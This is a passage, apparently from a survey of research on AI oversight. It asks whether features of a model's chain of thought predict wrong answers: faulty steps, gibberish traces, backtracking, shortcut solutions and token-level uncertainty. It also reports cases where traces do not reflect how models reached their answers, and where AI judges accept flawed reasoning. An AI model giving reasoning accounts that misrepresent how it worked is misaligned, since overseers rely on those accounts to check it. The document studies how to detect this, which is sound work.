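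In a preliminary check that comes closer to error detection, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the opposite answer. Simulation precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the model's other answers usually contradicted the forced explanation. Follow-up questions might therefore expose some bad rationales, but the model had not chosen these wrong answers itself, and when it does, its other answers may be consistent with the mistake.

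### Choosing what to check

A recruiter with limited time should first check the claims that the answer depends on. The hiring tool's false claim that a candidate had no management experience may well have affected her ranking. A wrong graduation year is probably harmless, as were many of the errors in describing medical images. If it's unclear whether an error mattered, the recruiter could correct it and ask the tool to rank the candidate again.

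An answer that contradicts its own rationale is also worth checking. In the HotpotQA results, the odds of error were about 8 to 10 times as high when there was such a contradiction. But most wrong answers had no contradiction, so its absence is only slightly reassuring. When InstructGPT explained before answering, a consistent explanation lowered the odds of error by only about a fifth.

Some rationales, such as an economic derivation, can't be checked against a passage or CV. The overseer may then need to solve the problem herself or ask someone else to. If the two answers differ, the rationale can help her find where the solutions diverge and decide which one is right.

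If the rationale reads strangely but she finds no false claim or contradiction in it, she has little reason to override the answer. In the quiz tournament, features of wording such as length and readability predicted correctness less well than GPT-4o's ratings of the content. Strange wording may still be a good reason to check the facts, as long as she also checks some of the rationales that read well. She would have missed the manga explanation if she had checked only the strangely worded ones.

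## Whether faulty reasoning steps predict wrong answers

A chain of thought lets the overseer check the model's reasoning step by step. A faulty step is a clearer reason to flag an answer than a sentence that merely reads strangely. In simple puzzles that resemble the model's training problems, a faulty step is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. This evidence weakens as the problems get harder, and in long chains of thought most faulty steps have no effect on the answer.

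### Checking every step with a program

Puduppully and colleagues took the manatee puzzle in the first section from a collection called iGSM. Another iGSM puzzle, simplified here, is about wildlife parks. Amboseli National Park has 19 bat caves with 11 animals each, 7 zebra paddocks with 7 animals each, and 22 otter pools with 22 animals each. Serengeti National Park has 5 more zebra paddocks than Amboseli has animals. The number of cheetah runs in Serengeti is 9 times the difference between its number of zebra paddocks and Amboseli's number of animals. How many cheetah runs does Serengeti have?

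Because the arithmetic wraps around at 23, Amboseli has 19 × 11 + 7 × 7 + 22 × 22 = 6 animals. Serengeti therefore has 11 zebra paddocks and 9 × (11 − 6) = 22 cheetah runs. The model matched each kind of exhibit with the animals from another kind, so it got 15 animals in Amboseli and 20 zebra paddocks in Serengeti. Its final answer was still correct, at 22, because 20 − 15 and 11 − 6 are both 5.

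This trace passes three of the checking program's four tests: it defines every name before using it, its arithmetic is correct, and its last step defines the quantity in the question. It fails the fourth because it calculates the number of animals in Amboseli from the wrong inputs. The program therefore flags the trace as invalid, even though its answer is correct.

The model behind this trace is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters. It learned only from valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. The manatee puzzle takes five. The researchers tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

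### An invalid trace as a warning sign

If an overseer flags invalid traces, those three percentages are the false-alarm rates. Even if every wrong answer had an invalid trace, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 200, 13 and 3 at the three lengths. The paper also counts the invalid traces among wrong answers, which gives the exact ratios.

| Operations | Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
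|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2% | 29 of 49 (59%) | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 120 | 59% |
| 20 | 17% | 554 of 686 (81%) | 256 of 3,410 (7.5%) | 10.8 | 68% |
| 21 | 22% | 796 of 911 (87%) | 397 of 3,185 (12.5%) | 7.0 | 67% |
| 22 | 32% | 1,179 of 1,320 (89%) | 595 of 2,776 (21.4%) | 4.2 | 66% |
| 23 | 42% | 1,611 of 1,720 (94%) | 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) | 3.0 | 68% |

The flag becomes much weaker from 20 operations upwards. Its precision hardly changes, but only because the model makes more errors on longer problems. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, flags with likelihood ratios of 120, 10.8 and 3.0 would have a precision of 86%, 36% and 14%, respectively. An overseer who had tested the flag on familiar problems would therefore trust it far too much on unfamiliar ones.

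A valid trace becomes more informative as the problems get longer. It lowers the odds of error by a factor of 2.4 at 15 operations and by a factor of 11 at 23 operations, where the share of wrong answers falls from 42% to 6%. On the longest problems, a valid trace is stronger evidence that an answer is right than an invalid trace is that it's wrong. Most of the remaining errors go undetected because the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one puzzle, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace passed because it used all the right quantities.

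An overseer reading the trace would rarely do as well as the program, which knows the structure of each problem. Among correct answers with invalid traces, 95% of the traces passed every test that uses only the trace at 15 operations, 78% at 20 and 51% at 23. Most of these traces used a wrong quantity, which a reader would notice only by comparing the step with the problem.

Faulty steps probably leave the answer correct more often in these puzzles than elsewhere. On puzzles with 23 operations, 377 correct answers came with a trace whose main fault was a wrong input. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Both are likely when every number lies between 0 and 22 and many are zero. A wrong dose in a medical calculation would be less likely to leave the answer correct.

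The pattern doesn't seem to come from too little training. After twice as many training steps, 29% of correct answers on puzzles with 23 operations still had invalid traces. But Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying results from small models and synthetic puzzles directly to the most capable systems. A good warning sign can quickly become less reliable, so anyone overseeing a larger model would have to measure the sign's false-alarm rate on that model.

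### Correct answers after irrelevant traces

The researchers also trained a model on traces from other problems. One test question described a place called Newt Nook, with 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and asked how many animals were there. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and chicken wings, then gave the correct answer, 7 (13 + 17 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23).

This model answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly without ever writing a valid trace. An overseer who flagged invalid traces would flag every answer, right or wrong, so the flags would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The model's accuracy fell as problems got longer, from nearly 100% on those with up to four operations to 20% on those with 15, which is not much better than always answering zero. Longer problems seem to require useful working, though not necessarily valid working.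 Another model, trained on traces whose opening sentences the researchers had scrambled, was as accurate as the ordinary model at every length, although none of its traces passed the checks either.

Unneeded steps can also come from training. When every training trace calculated all the quantities in the problem, the model did the same, averaging 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace at 15 operations. It was less accurate than the ordinary model at that length (86.5% against 98.8%) but more accurate at 23 operations (68.7% against 58.0%). The second difference could be chance, since two runs of the ordinary recipe differed by about as much. Either way, an overseer who took the extra steps as a sign of confusion would be flagging a learned style.

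Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found similar gaps between reasoning traces and answers in models that answer questions about a text. They worked mainly with two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. One question asked where Morus Hasratyan was also working while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace identifies the type of question and then the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on deliberately wrong traces, the Llama model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but still correctly answered that he worked at the museum.

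In models that researchers had trained to write wrong reasoning traces before right answers, a statistical test showed no significant link between whether the trace was correct and whether the answer was. Because of that training, the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. It also doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that the correctness of the trace and that of the answer were unrelated.

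On bAbI, a collection of short reading puzzles, a model trained on correct traces gave the right answer with a wrong trace on 71.5% of test questions, and the right answer with a right trace on only 22.6%. Checking for wrong traces would therefore have flagged about three-quarters of the correct answers, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1.3. The standard for a right trace may have been strict, since these puzzles typically need about three supporting facts and a wrong trace might miss just one.

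Traces that people find easy to follow don't necessarily come from better models. In a study with 100 participants, Bhambri and colleagues had different groups rate four kinds of trace. On measures of clarity, the short, verifiably correct traces scored 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, and the long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.3 to 3.5. Yet all but one of the tested models were most accurate after training on the R1 traces. The study compares models, not answers from the same model, so it doesn't give a likelihood ratio for a confusing trace.

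### Wrong plans with correct arithmetic

Many wrong answers follow from steps that each look sound. The detector in Hegde's retry study used only the question and the trace. It measured the share of equations that were true and checked whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether it calculated the requested quantity, and whether each step relied only on values from the question or an earlier step. It also considered the trace's wording. It flagged half of the wrong answers, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.741.

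Hegde argues that a better classifier using the same signals would not help much, because 67.1% of the wrong attempts contained no false equation. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model should have subtracted 3 and 4 from 16 and doubled the result to get $18. Instead, it wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The detector did not flag the attempt because all four equations are true and the trace uses every number in the question.

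A person would probably notice that multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense, but the detector did worse than chance on such cases. It flagged 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3% of the traces with correct answers. Passing an arithmetic check is therefore no evidence that a trace is free of this kind of error.

Hegde instead changes a number in the question and asks the model again. If the eggs sell for $5 instead of $2, the method in the Janet trace gives 5 × 41 = $205, while the correct answer is $45. The model answered $450, so it was not following its stated method consistently. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model's new answer with what its earlier method gives.

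On 847 questions where the test was possible, the model's answer to the changed question didn't match its original method for 83.6% of the wrong traces and 45.5% of the correct ones. A mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, although the test flagged 81% of the wrong plans and misread questions. A match was more useful because it raised the chance that the original answer was correct from 31.6% to 60.6%. Many mismatches arose because this weak model got the changed question wrong, so a stronger model might produce fewer false alarms. But a model that makes the same mistake on both questions will pass the test, as it would have in Janet's case by answering $205.

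### Errors that never reach the answer

Newer reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try ideas, abandon some and correct others. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in such traces depend on one another. Their program splits a trace into short segments, labels each one (as a plan, an inference or an assumption, for instance) and links it to the later segments that use it. They could then follow the links from a faulty step to see whether the final answer depended on it.

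When three reasoning models answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, 79.6% of their faulty steps did not contribute to a final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. In one chemistry problem, for example, a model calculated the mass of a group of atoms as 16 + 13 = 31, then corrected it to 16 + 29 = 45. An overseer who stopped reading at the first sum would flag an error that the model fixed later.

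These percentages are measured per step, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for answers. They do show why flagging an answer whenever its trace contains a faulty step is a poor rule for long traces. One of the models, QwQ-32B, wrote an average of 456 segments for each competition problem. If only 1% of segments were faulty and the errors occurred independently, about 99% of traces that long would contain at least one error, so the rule would flag nearly every answer, right or wrong.

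The overseer can do better by working backwards from the answer and checking only the steps it uses. Roughly 70% of the errors that fed into an answer led to a wrong one. She should also check whether a false statement is a deliberate assumption. A proof by contradiction assumes something false in order to refute it, and models often assume one possibility after another to see which works.

The model's corrections are worth reading too. Lee and colleagues found that where a trace explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were right. Other AI models labelled both the errors and the links between steps in this study, so some errors may be in the wrong category. The links also describe how the text fits together, which may differ from what influenced the model. They matched measurements of how strongly one step affected another inside the model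 little better than links from each step to its nearest neighbours did.

### Shortcuts behind right answers

A trace can also look wrong because the model has guessed or searched for an answer instead of deriving it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers to see which were prime, and multiplied groups of six until one gave the right product.

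The paper counts this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But it gives an overseer no reason to doubt the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes whose product matches the number must be the correct ones. Other shortcuts can more easily lead to a wrong answer. An example is recalling a chemical compound and checking that it fits some of the evidence, without ruling out other compounds.

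Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields labelled 300 of the solutions and found shortcuts in 35.2%. The sample deliberately included many solutions that an AI auditor had flagged, so this is not the rate of shortcuts among correct answers. For the full set, the researchers used a panel of three AI models whose instructions they had refined against part of the expert labels. The panel found shortcuts behind 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1. The rates for nine other models fell between these two.

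The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms in the expert sample. But with these error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained them, so the lower reported rates may be too high.

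The paper reports how often shortcuts appear in all answers and in correct ones, from which we can calculate how often they appear in wrong ones. The next table covers four of the eleven models and treats a shortcut as a sign that the answer is wrong.

| Model | Base rate | Wrong answers with a shortcut | Correct answers with a shortcut | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56% | 19% | 8% | 2.3 |
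| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 40% | 19% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 62% | 44% | 1.4 |

Across the eleven models, the ratio ranges from 0.9 to 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.7, a shortcut does not indicate whether the answer is right. It may still be a sign that the question is hard, since the panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Mixing easy and hard questions would therefore make shortcuts look like a better warning of wrong answers than they are.

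Ren and colleagues tried forbidding shortcuts. They told three of the stronger models to derive their answers properly or say that they couldn't. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of questions with a correct answer fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share with a wrong answer fell from 58.5% to about 44%. The instructions therefore removed about 8 correct answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 9 correct answers and 13 wrong ones, so the instructions were hardly better than chance at removing errors.

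### Noticing bad reasoning when the answer is right

All these figures apply only if someone notices the fault. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models and people notice serious flaws in the reasoning of mathematical solutions whose final answers are valid. They made the flaws by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine AI models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. Any lower grade counts here as a flag.

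OpenAI's o1, from 2024, flagged 25.2% of these flawed solutions, GPT-5 flagged 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 flagged the most, at 83.4%. People flagged 74.5%, but they were given only grade-school problems, while the models were also tested on harder ones. Both people and models had trouble noticing missing steps.

One solution was for a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It stated in grand language that the number of trucks had to be 20, but included no calculation of that number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and attributed to it an equation that it did not contain.

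Sun and colleagues attribute the models' acceptance of flawed solutions partly to the correct final answers. The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched and then judged the flawed reasoning acceptable. For four models whose internal workings they could examine, the researchers took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. This change alone led the models to reject between 50% and 87% of those solutions.

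Knowing the answer doesn't seem to help models find the faulty step. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked four smaller models to locate the first error in a reasoning trace. The models succeeded 58% to 67% of the time, and telling them the correct answer didn't consistently improve their results.

A judge that overlooks bad reasoning can be more useful to an overseer who only wants to know whether the answer is right. In the study by Sun and colleagues, every model flagged at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. o1 was at least 3.9 times as likely to flag a flawed solution when its answer was wrong as when it was right. This likelihood ratio was only about 1.2 for Claude Fable 5, a much better judge of reasoning, and 1.1 for people, who flagged 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. These ratios are rough, because the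 solutions with wrong answers contained different kinds of flaws from those with right answers.

The judges that excused bad reasoning could do so because they could solve nearly all the problems themselves. An overseer with such a judge could have it solve the problem and compare its answer with the one being checked. On problems the judge can't solve, she would need to check the reasoning itself, and a judge that is better at evaluating reasoning may be more useful.

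## Whether strange-reading chains of thought predict wrong answers

A chain of thought can look strange without containing a faulty step. It may lapse into random words, switch languages, change direction every few lines or run on for pages. Readers can spot these oddities without understanding the problem, but most are weak signs of a wrong answer or mean different things in different models. Outright gibberish is a stronger sign, although the best-documented case probably came from a badly run copy of the model.

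### Unreadable traces from DeepSeek R1

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often wrote reasoning traces that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave a coherent final response. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained in the same way.

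The R1 test used 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer options removed. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was. In the data that Jose released, 60 traces had illegibility scores of 7 or more, and 42 of them led to wrong answers. About 40% of all answers were wrong. The next table shows approximate counts reconstructed from these figures, with partly correct answers treated as not wrong.

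| | Wrong answer | Correct or partly correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly illegible trace (flag) | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Other trace (no flag) | 77 | 158 | 235 |
| Total | 119 | 176 | 295 |

Gibberish appeared in the chains of thought for 42 of the 119 wrong answers (a sensitivity of about 35%) and 18 of the 176 right answers (a false-alarm rate of about 10%). The likelihood ratio is about 3.5, nearly the same as for the false logic that physicians found in GPT-4's diagnostic rationales. Here, 40% of all answers were wrong, compared with 70% of those with gibberish, but that 70% would be much lower for a model that is rarely wrong.

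### A damaged deployment or a hard question

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that define the model, so many companies can host it, and some may configure it badly. In 2026 another researcher repeated the R1 test with Jose's code and the same grader, but used Novita as the hosting provider instead of Targon. An earlier attempt that used both Novita and Microsoft's Azure had returned many responses without a final answer.

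| | Original test (Targon) | Re-run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the re-run scored above 5. (Jose's paper reports a higher share of highly illegible traces, 29.4%, but the second researcher could not reproduce that figure from the released data.) Both providers apparently ran R1 compressed to eight bits per weight, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. Nobody could compare either version with DeepSeek's own, because the company no longer offered R1 through its API. Still, a version that writes readable text and gets more answers right is probably closer to the model DeepSeek released.

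The gibberish may have accompanied errors because the deployment was damaged, or because hard questions caused both. To test these explanations, the second researcher selected the questions whose three original traces had an average illegibility score of at least 7. On these questions, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the answers in the re-run. Difficulty can't explain that gap, because the questions are the same.

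Difficulty seems to explain part of the original association. In the re-run, the error rate was 48% on the questions that had produced gibberish and 28.8% overall, so those questions were harder than average. The odds of an error on them were 2.3 times as high as on the full set in the re-run, and 5.3 times as high in the original test. If the re-run's factor of 2.3 reflects difficulty, the damaged deployment contributed roughly another factor of 2.3. Both factors are rough because they come from a small subset of the 100 questions.

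Jose accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and left the paper without good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the grader may have given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

Jose disagreed that the gibberish was useless to the model. Illegible text may help a model reach the right answer even if readable reasoning would help it more. In one of the paper's experiments, models had to answer from traces cut off where they became illegible, and accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the missing text mattered, although the cut could also have removed useful legible working. The second researcher agreed that the text might be better than nothing and had meant only that R1 would have done better with legible reasoning.

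Jose had also collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Many individual questions did show a correlation, but it was positive for some and negative for others. A damaged deployment could produce this pattern if it made the model less accurate on certain questions whether or not a particular trace was visibly garbled. The pooled likelihood ratio of 3.5 would then overstate how strongly a garbled trace predicts a wrong answer on one attempt at a known question.

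An overseer who sees a gibberish trace has good reason to run the question again through another provider. On the questions with the worst traces, switching providers reduced the number of wrong answers by about 30 per 100. Switching is much more promising than the retries Hegde measured, in which the same small model tried again. Several garbled traces are also a reason to suspect the deployment's other answers, including those with readable traces.

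A readable trace doesn't show that the answer is right. In the re-run, 28.8% of the answers were wrong, and none of those had a highly illegible trace, so a flag for gibberish would have caught none of them. Gibberish may also be rare in other leading models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace includes everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored high on both when tested on challenging benchmarks.

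Jose's description of illegible traces includes both random words and changes of language, but a change of language is less strange. An overseer who can't read a passage in Chinese can have it translated and check it like any other reasoning.

### Backtracking, repetition and length

A readable trace may still seem hesitant or repetitive. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) studied such patterns in logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula made of clauses, such as "A or B" and "not-A or B", and the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. In this example, making B true satisfies both. A separate program called a solver determines the right answer. The researchers chose puzzles of a difficulty at which each model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

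A program labelled every sentence in a trace by its role:

- planning what to examine next
- assigning values to the variables
- checking clauses
- backtracking, which means rejecting or revising an earlier assumption
- giving the final answer
- anything else

The researchers used these labels to calculate, among other things, the share of sentences in each role, how often the trace returned to a recent pattern of roles, how varied the sequence was, and how early the final answer began. None of these features depends on whether a sentence is true.

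The clearest differences came from 105 comparisons in which Llama3-8B got a puzzle wrong and Qwen3-14B got the same puzzle right. The wrong traces were shorter, averaging 40 sentences against 60 for the correct ones, and more repetitive. Checking made up 61% of their sentences, compared with 49% in the correct traces, and their final answers began earlier. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern "premature verification collapse", in which the model settles into repetitive checking and commits to an answer too soon.

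Some of these differences may come from the two models rather than from whether their answers were correct. Wrong traces from Llama3-8B were longer than correct ones from the larger Llama3-70B. An overseer usually judges answers from one model, so the supplementary comparisons of the same model's wrong and correct attempts at the same puzzle are more useful to her.

| Model | Backtracking, wrong / correct | Sentences, wrong / correct | Checking, wrong / correct |
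|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.9% / 2.1% | 40.7 / 41.1 | 60% / 63% |
| Llama3-70B | 1.8% / 0.6% | 35.8 / 36.2 | 63% / 66% |
| OLMo2-13B | 3.2% / 0.9% | 26.6 / 30.7 | 73% / 80% |

Traces with wrong answers contained more backtracking and were slightly shorter, the only two signs that held clearly in all three models. They also contained slightly less checking, the reverse of the pattern between models, but this difference was statistically significant only for OLMo2-13B. An overseer who had learned from the comparison between models to distrust constant checking would have tended to flag traces with correct answers.

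Puzzle difficulty can't explain the backtracking result, because each pair used the same puzzle. But the effect is hard to notice when reading the traces. Multiplying the share of backtracking sentences by the trace length gives an average of about 1.6 such sentences in a wrong Llama3-8B trace and 0.8 in a correct one. For the other two models, both averages are below one.

Backtracking can also help. In the longer traces that Lee and colleagues mapped, replacement steps were right more often than the steps they replaced. A model may backtrack more in failed attempts because it has run into more trouble, even if backtracking often helps it recover. An overseer who sees "wait, that's wrong" should therefore check whether the revision is sound before counting the backtracking against the answer.

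### Setting a threshold for each model

Sourav and Balwani also tried to use the features as a warning before the model had finished. Because normal values differ between models, they measured each feature against the model's own correct traces at the same difficulty:

z = (value in this trace − average in correct traces) / standard deviation in correct traces

Suppose backtracking makes up 2% of sentences in one model's correct traces, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A trace with 5% backtracking has a z-score of 3, which is very unusual. The same trace would look ordinary for a model whose correct traces average 6% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, because its z-score would be −0.5.

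The researchers set the thresholds on half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half. The detector flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, and 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's, typically 17.5 sentences ahead. It flagged only 35.7% of Llama3-70B's, with no typical lead.

These percentages are sensitivities, and the paper does not give the false-alarm rates, which the researchers say a practical evaluation would need. For Llama3-8B, the detector's likelihood ratio would be 4 if it also flagged 20% of correct traces, but 1.3 if it flagged 60% of them. The true rate may be closer to 60%, because the detector's score rose above chance only near the end of a trace, while most of its flags came much earlier.

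On puzzles with no solution, the Llama and OLMo models often kept testing possible solutions and then claimed to have found one, when they should have proved that none existed. The trace's organisation separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91, even without the features that directly reflected the answer. But testing possible solutions is the right approach when a puzzle has one, so an overseer who doesn't know whether a solution exists can't treat it as a sign of error. She can instead substitute the model's proposed values into the formula and check whether every clause holds.

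Llama3-70B corrected 6 of its 52 false claims of a solution when given a general request to try again, and 44 when told to split the puzzle into cases and look for contradictions. In the earlier notation, R rose from 11.5% to 84.6%. But the more detailed instructions also mentioned that the puzzle might have no solution, and the researchers used them only on puzzles without one. On a mixed set, the same hint might turn some correct answers into wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't measure the D an overseer would need.

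### Uncertainty that a reader cannot see

A model can be uncertain without writing "perhaps" or "wait". At each point in a trace, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes one of them. It might write "so the answer is 200" whether it gave "200" a probability of 95% or 40%. It could also write "hmm" with near certainty, because its training data contained "hmm" at similar points.

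In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured this hidden uncertainty in three ways in five small models. The first measure, entropy, is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The second is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. The third uses gradients to estimate how much the probability would change if the model's weights were slightly different, which requires access to the weights.

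The researchers applied each measure to the next token and to the eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was correct. The next table gives the AUROC of the simpler of two classifiers on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Hegde also used, and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

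| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The signal predicted wrong answers fairly well for every model on the mathematics problems. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, although a short solution may be nearly finished by then. On the logic problems, the signal's predictions were close to chance for two of the models.

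These figures combine results from different questions, and each model answered each question only once, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise hard questions. Grünefeld and colleagues did not compare answers to the same question. In that kind of comparison, the certainty score in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* lost most of its value.

Uncertainty was usually higher in wrong traces and usually fell less as they progressed. The shape of the uncertainty curve was less consistent across models. In Llama 3.1, correct traces had straighter curves, while in the models trained for long reasoning, wrong traces did. As with Sourav and Balwani's features, a rule learned on one kind of model could get predictions backwards on another.

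These measures can flag a step that a reader might accept, as one question about dice shows. Qwen 3 had to calculate how much more likely one event was than another. Its chain of thought correctly gave the probabilities as 50% and 25%, then included both their difference and their ratio as possible answers. It answered with the ratio, 200%, but the expected answer was the difference, 25%. A reader might find the ratio a reasonable interpretation, but the hidden uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its local average at the point where the model chose it.

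A single spike would not have been enough to identify the error, however, because the model's correct answer to a similar question also had a spike where it chose the difference. The largest spikes in both traces came at the opening and at the heading of the final answer, where nothing was wrong. These measurements may be useful to someone who can record token probabilities and test a classifier on her own cases, but they don't support treating hesitant wording as a substitute for token probabilities.

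### Whether a readable trace is more likely to be right

If strange traces are a weak sign of error, clear ones may be a weak sign of correctness. *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and LSAT (law school admission) questions. It measured each trace's length, the share of sentences that nearly repeated an earlier one, and how much the trace backtracked.

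They also introduced transfer utility, a measure of how well a trace guides a weaker model. The weaker model receives the first three sentences and tries to finish the problem, then tries again with the first six, and so on. Transfer utility is its average accuracy over all these attempts. A trace scores higher if it explains each step early than if it skips important steps until the end.

The measures often did not match one another or accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. On the mathematics problems, its traces averaged 581 tokens and had a transfer utility of 35%, while Kimi-K2's averaged 2,164 tokens and had a transfer utility of 60%. GPT-OSS-120B was right 96% of the time and Kimi-K2 93%. Across all models and subjects, transfer utility correlated at 0.68 with trace length and −0.39 with accuracy.

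Repetition was no better at predicting wrong answers. On the LSAT questions, 48% of Qwen3-4B's sentences nearly repeated an earlier one, yet the model answered 62% of questions correctly. Gemma-3-12B nearly repeated itself in only 13% of its sentences but answered just 28% of questions correctly. As in Bhambri and colleagues' comparison of models, tidier writing did not always mean higher accuracy.

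Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores track legibility. A reward model scores responses during training, usually by how much people are expected to prefer them. Scores from two such models correlated weakly with transfer utility (−0.26 and −0.30). When the researchers kept only the 1,761 problems that all 12 reasoning models had answered correctly, the correlations shrank to −0.08 and −0.09, so the apparent link had come mainly from differences in accuracy. One reward model's scores remained moderately correlated (0.44) with how evenly a trace's helpful steps were spread out, which is one aspect of legibility.

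Legibility may be more useful for checking an answer than for guessing whether it is right. To keep difficulty constant, the researchers had a model insert an error into correct traces and carry it through to a wrong answer. They had another model, Phi-3-Mini, judge whether each trace was fully correct. Phi-3-Mini is small and could solve only 21% of the mathematics problems by itself. Its balanced accuracy as a judge, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no flag, was 0.87 on mathematics, 0.65 on the LSAT and 0.57 on science.

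On mathematics, its flags were more precise for models with higher transfer utility (correlation 0.90), and most of this link remained after the researchers accounted for length. On science questions, the link disappeared. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), the conference version of the study, also reports a weaker benefit for reasoning that depends on facts. Readers can use a clear trace to check a calculation, but they can't use it to check a chemistry claim if they don't know the chemistry.

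Transfer utility can't be used to flag a new answer as wrong, because calculating it requires the correct answer. But it could help an organisation choose which model to oversee. A model that spells out every step in long traces may be more tiring to read than one that writes short, polished traces, but its mistakes may be easier to catch.

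## How overseers judge explanations

Two overseers can read the same explanation and disagree about whether it looks wrong. The one who flags it may be better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or may just be more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory provides separate measures of an overseer's skill and suspicion.

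### Discriminability and criterion

The theory uses the suspicion scores and the cutoff from the first section. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures how readily she accepts answers. Both come from her sensitivity and false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

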